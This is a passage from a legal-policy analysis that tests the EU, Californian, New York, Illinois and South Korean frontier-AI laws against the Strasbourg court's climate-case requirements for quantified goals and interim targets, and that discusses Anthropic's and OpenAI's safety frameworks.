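When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, which did not exempt it from Article 55.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not a separate offence. To fine a signatory, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, such as a failure to mitigate a systemic risk or to hand over information. The broken commitment could be important evidence, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Code therefore has some legal effect, but a number or deadline that appears only in the Code is not a binding target set by a legislature, so it cannot count under the strict reading of paragraph 550. It might count under the functional reading, depending on how firmly the Commission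 ties it to Article 55.

### California's SB 53

California built its law around the developer's own safety framework. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

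Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state. Frontier developers of any size must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

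The revenue test counts the whole company's revenue, so a retailer that trained a frontier model would qualify as large because of its shop sales, while a start-up with billions in investment but few sales would not. A firm that only fine-tunes somebody else's model probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the firm itself has used or intends to use. The legislature acknowledged part of the problem in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that additional legislation may then be needed.

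The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and confidential summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a company that ignored its framework for six months might have committed one violation or many.

The penalty clause also covers fewer companies than the duties do, because it applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident but faces no civil penalty under this clause if it doesn't. New York and Illinois copied this gap. Other laws might still apply to such a company, and employees in California can sue over retaliation against whistleblowers regardless of the developer's size.

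SB 53 does not expressly empower any agency to stop a release or recall a model, as the Commission can in the EU. It also does not directly require developers to reduce catastrophic risk to a particular level. But a developer that fails to comply with its own published framework violates the law, so its commitments are enforceable. In this respect California's law is firmer than the EU's, where the Code's commitments are voluntary. How much the Attorney General can enforce through these commitments depends on how much the developer includes in its framework.

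The Act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. This would be true even without the clause saying so, because valid federal law overrides state law. More unusually, the Act also gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract that a frontier developer has signed with a federal body. A federal agency might therefore be able to free a developer from part of the Act by contract, without a vote in Congress.

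### The two auditing laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two further laws on AI auditing. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the country.

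The description is fair, but developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California (section 8898.4 of the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A developer might still want an audit, because it would be relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from its model.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits covered by the law. Registered auditors must meet independence standards, and the agency can remove them from the registry for violations. Together, the two laws may give California a supply of credible auditors, but SB 53 still only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties.

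### New York and Illinois

New York passed a stricter law than California's and then amended it to match California's more closely. The amendment Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the law's computing-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and later violations now cost at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

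The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds as SB 53 and largely the same duties. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the public Empire AI consortium.

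New York's law differs from California's mainly in its regulator. The Act creates a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, which large developers must fund. They must also file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their owners and contacts, before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act has no provision for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

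The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, highlights this power. The Act specifically allows the office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so New York could demand more information from developers without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. It would be harder to argue that New York's office could limit acceptable risk, because its rules must implement an Act that contains no such limit.

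Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It has the same two thresholds, and its penalties match New York's, including $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security shares oversight with the state's Attorney General, who alone can sue for the larger penalties. Illinois adds a mandatory annual audit by an independent third party. The disclosure duty starts in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028.

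Illinois also lets developers substitute compliance with federal law for more of its requirements than California or New York does. In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal law, if the state has designated one. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal law can count as compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that such a law would also have to match the state's standards on risk mitigation and independent audits.

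Individuals have little power to enforce any of these laws. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, California has no such express bar, but only its Attorney General can seek the civil penalty. A resident who thinks a developer has ignored its framework can complain to the authorities, but cannot seek the penalty if the authorities do nothing.

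The three laws nevertheless reach far beyond the states that passed them. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring concludes that their text covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be harder.

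### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines support for the AI industry with rules on uses and models. Like the EU's, its rules on "high-impact" AI cover sensitive uses such as hiring and lending. Article 32 serves as the frontier-AI law. It applies to systems trained with more computation than a threshold the government sets by decree, currently 10²⁶ operations, and the Ministry of Science and ICT can narrow the class with further criteria. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

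The Act covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea, and the larger ones must appoint a domestic representative. The duties in Article 32 have no revenue threshold.

Like Article 55 of the EU's Act, Article 32 imposes a direct duty to mitigate risks, but the Korean penalty is much weaker. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it, but the Korean Act provides for a fine only if the company disobeys, with a maximum of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California. Such a developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or losing the Korean government's goodwill than about the Korean fine.

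### China and Switzerland

China regulates AI services heavily but does not appear to have any binding rule specifically on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Its 2023 Interim Measures require many providers of public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, mainly to control illegal content and protect personal data. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but leaves the details open. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. China therefore has no law comparable to the others, although the authorities could use their existing powers to stop a service that alarmed them.

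Switzerland has decided against a general AI law. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and to change Swiss law mostly sector by sector. Rules that apply across sectors would be limited to central questions of fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Federal Council asked for a consultation draft of the law by the end of 2026, along with a plan for non-binding measures such as industry agreements.

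Switzerland has no binding rules on frontier AI. The draft may improve transparency and protection against discrimination, but the government's decision did not call for special duties on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Switzerland, though a Swiss company that offers a model in the EU must comply with it. People in Switzerland may benefit indirectly if developers make a model safer for the EU market and offer the same version in Switzerland.

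### The five laws compared

| Law | Whom it covers | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
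| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | Same as New York |
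| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Operators of AI systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet the ministry's further criteria; no revenue threshold | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000), for disobeying an order |

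## First requirement: an overall goal with a date and a number

Under the Court's requirement (a), a state must set a date for reaching carbon neutrality and a carbon budget or an equivalent figure. Both must fit "the overarching goal for national and/or global climate-change mitigation commitments".

A date alone does very little to limit a country's total emissions. Two countries of the same size could both reach net zero in 2050, yet one could emit twice as much as the other before then by delaying its cuts until the 2040s. The Court also called it "obvious" that a particular state's compliance with the Convention could not be judged by the Paris Agreement's global temperature limits alone, because each state has to define its own path (§ 547).

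### The dispute over Switzerland's carbon budget

Switzerland had set a date in an act that was not yet in force, but had not set a number. The KlimaSeniorinnen association proposed one by taking the IPCC's estimate of what the world could still emit and giving every person on Earth an equal share from 2020 onwards. On that basis, Switzerland had a remaining budget of 0.44 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 0.33 billion tonnes for an 83% chance. If the country cut its CO2 emissions by 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, it would use up the larger budget by about 2034 and the smaller by about 2030 (§ 569).

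The Swiss government, citing a 2012 policy brief, replied that there was no established method for determining a country's carbon budget. It admitted that it had not determined a budget for Switzerland, but argued that its climate policy came close to one because the policy was based on internal assessments from 2020 that had gone into its Paris Agreement pledge (§ 570).

The European Court of Human Rights was "not convinced" that a state could have effective climate rules without quantifying its emissions limits in some way. It noted that the IPCC stresses the importance of carbon budgets and that a Paris pledge could hardly make up for the lack of a budget. It also pointed out that the European Climate Law provides for indicative budgets and that, in the *Neubauer* case of 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had rejected the argument that nobody could determine a national budget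 (§ 571). The German court accepted that the available estimates were uncertain and did not treat any of them as an exact limit, but it held that the legislature had to take them into account.

The Swiss government did have a point, because scientists can estimate how much the world may still emit but cannot settle how to divide that amount fairly among countries. One principle is equal shares per person, but counting past emissions or wealth would leave Switzerland with a smaller share. The Court did not choose between these principles. It objected that Switzerland had no domestic measure "attempting to quantify" its remaining budget (§ 572), which suggests that it would have treated a debatable figure much more leniently than no figure.

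### The Committee of Ministers and "a method of its choice"

The Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments, has since had to decide what kind of figure satisfies the judgment. In its first report to the Committee, in autumn 2024, Switzerland argued that the judgment did not require a specific carbon budget and that no internationally recognised method for setting one existed, according to e-mc2.gr's *Switzerland told it must do better on climate*. The government still predicted emissions of about 660 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent for 2020 to 2050 if the country meets its targets, Swissinfo reported.

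This is one and a half times the association's larger figure of 440 million tonnes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since "CO2 equivalent" includes other greenhouse gases, but the main difference is in how the two sides calculated them. The government added up the emissions its existing targets allow. As KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026) puts it, such a projection shows how much of the global budget Switzerland intends to claim, not how much it is entitled to. *Statement on the Approach Used by Switzerland* (2025), an expert statement the association filed, also criticises the government for not starting from a global budget tied to a temperature limit and a probability of staying within it.

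In March 2025 the Committee noted "with interest" that Switzerland had evaluated a first carbon budget, but asked the government to demonstrate further that its climate rules relied on a quantification, "through a carbon budget or otherwise" (Council of Europe's *H46-30 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025)). Six months later the Committee seemed largely satisfied on this point. It "strongly welcomed" the new Swiss legislation and noted that Switzerland, "by a method of its choice", had quantified the future emissions corresponding to its measures and timeline (Council of Europe's *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025)).

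"Noted" is a weaker word than "welcomed", and the Committee did not endorse the Swiss method. According to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, the Committee thought the question of how a state should calculate a national budget was too complex for it to settle. But it did not ask for another calculation. The case remains open for other reasons. Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz* reports that on 4 December 2026 the Committee saw a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target and asked how it planned to meet it. The next review is due by December 2027, according to RFJ's *Aînées pour le climat* (2026).

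For now, this makes the test for the number fairly lenient. A state can apparently set its targets first and calculate the total afterwards, although Eckes, in her study of the EU's 2040 target, said the judgment rules this out. Baehr (2025), the association's lead counsel, also argues that states have a duty to establish a fair budget compatible with 1.5°C. The Court may still agree with them, because the Committee is supervising one judgment against one state and its decisions do not bind the Court in later cases.

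Even the lenient version required Switzerland to add up its future emissions, which it could do only because it had by then put targets for every period up to 2050 into law. The equivalent for AI would be an official estimate of the risk of catastrophe that remains if every developer obeys the law. The estimate might be uncomfortably high and its method open to criticism, but the public would know what level of risk its government was accepting. None of the five frontier-AI laws requires a government to produce such an estimate.

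### How the laws define the harm

The five laws describe what they are meant to prevent, and some of them use numbers. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". This definition covers harms ranging from engineered pandemics to large-scale discrimination, but gives no number for any of them.

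California's SB 53 is narrower and more exact. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident, to which a frontier model materially contributes, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in much the same way. Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act refers to risks throughout a system's life but sets no threshold of harm.

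The Californian numbers define how severe an incident has to be but don't limit how likely it may be, much as a climate law might define dangerous warming without limiting emissions. One developer might estimate the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. If both risks are "material", both developers must address them in their safety frameworks, but the Act does not make the first developer's release unlawful on the ground that 1 in 100 is too high.

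The EU and South Korea go further by directly requiring developers to mitigate risks. But they set no level to which the risk must fall, so a company that slightly reduces a large risk has mitigated it. The European Commission can demand further measures if an evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It would then have to decide case by case how much risk is too much, without a general standard that developers or the public could know beforehand.

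The other prominent number in the laws is the amount of computation that brings a developer within their scope. This threshold is not a limit either, because a company may train a model with a hundred times that amount if it fulfils the duties that apply.

New York came closest to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The standard had no number, but judges routinely apply standards of reasonableness, and a court could have found that a particular release violated it. The amendment of March 2026 removed the prohibition before it took effect.

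### What a risk cap would look like

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what a quantified goal for AI might involve. Suppose a state allows each frontier developer at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Suppose also that there are five such developers, that each uses its full allowance and that the risks are independent of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

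- in one year, 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5, or about 1 in 2,000
- over ten years, 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50, or about 0.5%

A limit that sounds strict for one company therefore allows a total risk across all companies that voters might well find too high. If five more developers enter the market, that total roughly doubles, even though every company still complies.

The five developers' risks are probably not independent. Developers use similar methods, and attackers who find a way round one company's safeguards will try it on the others. If failures tend to happen in the same years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than if the risks were independent. If all five developers could only fail together, that chance would be 1 in 10,000 a year, but there would be five failures in any year that had one. However the risks are related, the chance over ten years cannot exceed 0.5%, the sum of the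 fifty yearly allowances, as long as each developer stays within its cap.

Under an overall goal in the sense of (a), the state would first decide how much risk the country as a whole should bear, say 1 in 10,000 a year, and then divide it among developers. If five developers shared it equally, each would get about 1 in 50,000. Somebody would have to decide whether a newcomer gets a share and, if so, whose share shrinks. Governments face a similar problem when they distribute a carbon budget among industries. No developer can solve this allocation problem by choosing a threshold for its own models, however responsible that threshold is.

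The date would be easy to set, because the state could tighten the cap in stages, for example to a tenth of its original level after five years.

### Looking for an international goal

In the Swiss case, the Court could build on carbon neutrality, a goal that states had already accepted. Under the wording of (a), a national commitment can also serve as the goal, so a government that had announced its own limit on AI risk might be held to it. No government with a frontier-AI law appears to have announced one, so the international texts are the only remaining possible source of a goal.

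The most obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, because it comes from the same organisation as the Court's own treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Switzerland signed in March 2025 but was still preparing the necessary legislation in 2026. Wider ratification would not help much with requirement (a). The treaty imposes general duties on risk and obliges its parties to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it sets no level of acceptable risk and no deadline for reaching one. It also lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or to address their risks by other means, and it largely exempts national security.

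The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised to define their own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The governments' promise at the same summit is more relevant to requirement (a). Ministers from 27 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and South Korea, and from the EU declared that they intended to identify thresholds of severe risk and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. That summit, in February 2025, produced no thresholds.

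If governments had kept to the plan in the Seoul statement, a court might now have figures to apply. The statement was not binding, but neither were the conference decisions that the Dutch Supreme Court relied on in *Urgenda*. Those decisions contained emission figures, whereas the Seoul statement contains only an intention to look for figures. A court can hardly hold a state to figures that governments have not yet produced.

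The third candidate is the accord that President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord would be useless as an anchor in Strasbourg because it is voluntary, it concerns how companies supervise themselves rather than how much risk they may create, and it is between some American companies and one government, which is not bound by the Convention.

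### Can anyone put a number on AI risk?

A government defending its AI law against requirement (a) would probably argue, as Switzerland did, that no established method exists for producing the number. The Court's answer to Switzerland shows that this argument can fail. Missing data is also a weak reason for not trying to produce one, since the Court does not expect authorities to have complete data before they decide (§ 539).

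The argument is much stronger for AI than it was for Switzerland, though. The Swiss dispute was about how to share out a quantity that scientists had already estimated, whereas experts disagree about the quantity itself for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly moved closer together. Incidents with 50 victims must be more likely than extinction, but there is little reason to expect better agreement about them.

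A second difference is that the state can check emissions every year but can hardly observe a small probability of disaster. If the five developers in the example went ten years without a catastrophe, those fifty developer-years would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a yearly risk above about 6% per developer, which is nearly 600 times the cap. It would take about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to confirm from experience alone that the yearly risk per developer was within the cap of 1 in 10,000. A regulator would therefore have to rely on models, tests and expert judgement, and a developer that wanted to release its product would have a strong incentive to choose favourable assumptions.

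The Court could also point to the EU and to German judges when it told Switzerland that the task was possible. No government has quantified the overall risk from frontier AI in a law, so the first government a court ordered to do so would have no model to follow.

Quantification is still possible. The American nuclear regulator has long used a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core, which it adopted before the world's reactors had run for 10,000 years in total. Engineers estimated the risk by working out how pumps, valves and operators might fail in combination. The comparison is limited because nobody understands the inside of a frontier model nearly as well as engineers understand a reactor's parts. A looser method is to sort risks into broad bands of likelihood, based largely on expert judgement. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register does this for dangers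 as different as pandemics and terrorist attacks, and its lowest band is below 0.2%.

It would therefore be unreasonable for a court to demand a precise and binding cap on AI risk today. It would be more reasonable to demand an attempt to estimate the risk, such as an official range for each main type of catastrophe, published with its assumptions and the disagreements among experts. The Court faulted Switzerland for not trying to quantify its emissions limits, and the Committee of Ministers later let it choose its own method. A range of 0.01% to 2% a year would be far less precise than a carbon budget, but a government that published one would come closer to meeting requirement (a) than a government that published nothing. The width of such a range would also be a reason for caution.

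### Grades for the five laws

All five laws fail requirement (a) on the strict reading, under which the state itself must have set the target. The EU and South Korea do not get a "partly met" for their duty to mitigate risks, although one could call it a goal without a measure. A developer must be able to miss a goal, and it is hard to say how much mitigation would be too little. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk would have earned a "partly met", because a developer could have broken it by releasing a model that was too dangerous.

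Under the functional reading, a substitute that serves the same purpose also counts. In the three American states, the thresholds in a large developer's published framework have some legal force. But the company chooses the limit and can change it, and nobody adds up the risks of different companies, so the requirement is at most partly met. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define the level of systemic risk they accept, and its limited legal effect is just enough for the same grade. South Korea's Article 32 does not require companies to commit to any limit.

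| Law | Strict reading | Functional reading | Closest thing to an overall goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Not met | Partly met | Duty to mitigate systemic risks, with acceptance levels that providers set under the Code |
| California, SB 53 | Not met | Partly met | Developer's own thresholds, which it must follow while they stand |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not met | Partly met | Same as California |
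| Illinois, SB 315 | Not met | Partly met | Same as California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Not met | Not met | Duty to mitigate risks, without any stated limit |

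## Second requirement: intermediate targets and a path to the goal

The Court's requirement (b), which Cornerstone Barristers' *Pioneering Verdict* reproduces, is that a state set interim targets and a path to its overall goal. The state may divide these by sector or another way, but they must be "deemed capable, in principle" of reaching the goal in time. The Court reasoned that a state with only a distant goal can put off the work and leave a disproportionate burden to future generations (§ 549). A government that promises net zero by 2050 will be out of office long before anyone can check the result, but people can soon judge whether it is serious by its progress towards a 2030 target.

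The words "in principle" make the test fairly lenient. A state doesn't have to prove that its plan will work, and Switzerland failed simply because it had no statutory targets for 2025 to 2030. But the steps do have to lead to the goal. During supervision of the Swiss case, the NGO Coalition's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Rule 9.2 Submission* (2024) argued that a timeline for cutting emissions is "arbitrary and ineffective" unless it rests on a quantified fair share of the global effort. The coalition was campaigning for a strict carbon budget, and the Committee of Ministers later accepted something looser. Its point is still a problem for AI law, because none of the five frontier-AI laws sets an overall goal, so nobody can show that any series of steps would reach it. One can only ask whether a law contains steps that would keep risk down as models become more capable.

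### What a step could be

The steps in an AI law would work better if they depended on capabilities rather than dates, because nobody knows what models will be able to do in 2030. The law could require separate safeguards for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or escape control, much as a climate law sets separate targets for transport and buildings.

The intermediate targets would follow from the goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state caps the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year per developer. Without safeguards, a model at one level of capability would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and a model at the next level 1 in 100. Safeguards would then have to remove 90% of the risk at the lower level and 99% at the higher one. A developer that reached the higher level with safeguards that still removed only 90% of the risk would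 exceed the cap tenfold.

States already scale safety requirements to the level of danger in other fields. An EU directive on biological agents at work sorts pathogens into four risk groups, and laboratories that handle the more dangerous groups must have stricter containment. No frontier-AI law has an equivalent. The nearest substitute is the developer's own safety framework.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

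The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks signatories to define "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though a provider may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each of these, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the provider has always considered the next level of capability in advance. For other systemic risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

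The framework must also describe, in general terms, which safeguards the provider would need at each tier. It must contain acceptance criteria, the provider's rules for deciding whether each risk, and the model's overall systemic risk, is acceptable. The provider has to apply them with a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, capabilities can improve after the assessment, and users can get round safeguards.

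The Code also requires a provider to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The provider may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. None of the five laws comes closer to a dated pathway than this forecast. Unlike a climate target, however, it predicts when the danger will grow and does not commit anyone to reducing it. The provider and the AI Office can use it to check whether the safeguards for the next tier will be ready in time.

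The provider sets the level of each tier. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, offers a template framework in which the sample tier for cyber risk is reached when a model can autonomously carry out attacks of a stated sophistication. According to the template, developers can customise this language, and the Code does not prescribe it. Two companies could therefore set their tiers at quite different levels and both follow the Code.

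### What the American laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors. Three of them resemble intermediate steps. The developer must describe how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations based on the results of its assessments, and how it reviews those mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". They may have several tiers, but the Act requires neither tiers nor a forecast.

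Illinois's law has the same list as California's, in the same words. New York's differs slightly. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the text from the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

All three laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which also gives it a reason to write its thresholds loosely. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to withhold any model above a precise threshold than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". New York's requirement for detail should help a little. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency, which is accurate on this point.

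### Setting, changing and crossing a threshold

How far a developer's threshold can substitute for a state's target depends on who sets the threshold, who may change it, and what must happen when a model crosses it.

The developer sets the threshold in the EU and in all three states. The EU has more control over the result, because the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and the Commission could decide that a provider's tiers leave systemic risks unmitigated, in breach of Article 55. No official in California, New York or Illinois has an express power to reject a threshold because it is too high. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate. No authority has come closer to deeming the steps capable of meeting a goal, but the assessment covered the Code's method and did not approve any company's tiers.

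The developer may also change the threshold. Under the Code, a provider may update its framework "as appropriate" and has five business days after confirming the change to give the AI Office access to it. It must record how and why it made the change, and it must still justify its criteria, but the Code's rules on updates set no waiting period between a change and a release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore seems too optimistic when it argues that the duty to define criteria in advance stops providers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. In the three American states, a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. The public could therefore learn of a weaker threshold after the company has already relied on it.

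The Code is much firmer than the state laws about what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The state laws attach no fixed consequence to a threshold, so the developer has to do whatever its framework provides, which may be to stop or only to hold a meeting.

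South Korea's Article 32 requires no thresholds, so there is nothing to test.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for years the best-known example of a framework with real steps. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that in this situation the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

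Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic argued that some of its old promises made sense only if other companies matched them, since a careful developer that stopped alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

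GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the promise about future ones that had made the policy resemble a pathway.

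SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks but did not prevent the change. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and in December 2025 the company had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the Californian law. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary policy, it was probably never enforceable. The policy arguably also fits SB 53's broad definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Even if it does, Anthropic only had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it published both on the day the change took effect. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

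EU law constrained Anthropic somewhat more. The company had signed the Code, so it was still committed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it judged unacceptable, regardless of any change to its own policy. Pointing to a reckless competitor would be a poor argument that a risk is acceptable. But Anthropic judges acceptability by its own criteria, and in February 2026 the Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models. The duties under New York's and Illinois's laws had not begun, and South Korea's Act has no rule on such pledges.

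### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Less than seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

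Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical and paused the internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

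OpenAI's case is better evidence for developer-set thresholds than Anthropic's. OpenAI defined a danger level in advance, recognised that a model had reached it, and changed both its internal work and the product it released, which is roughly what a step is supposed to achieve.

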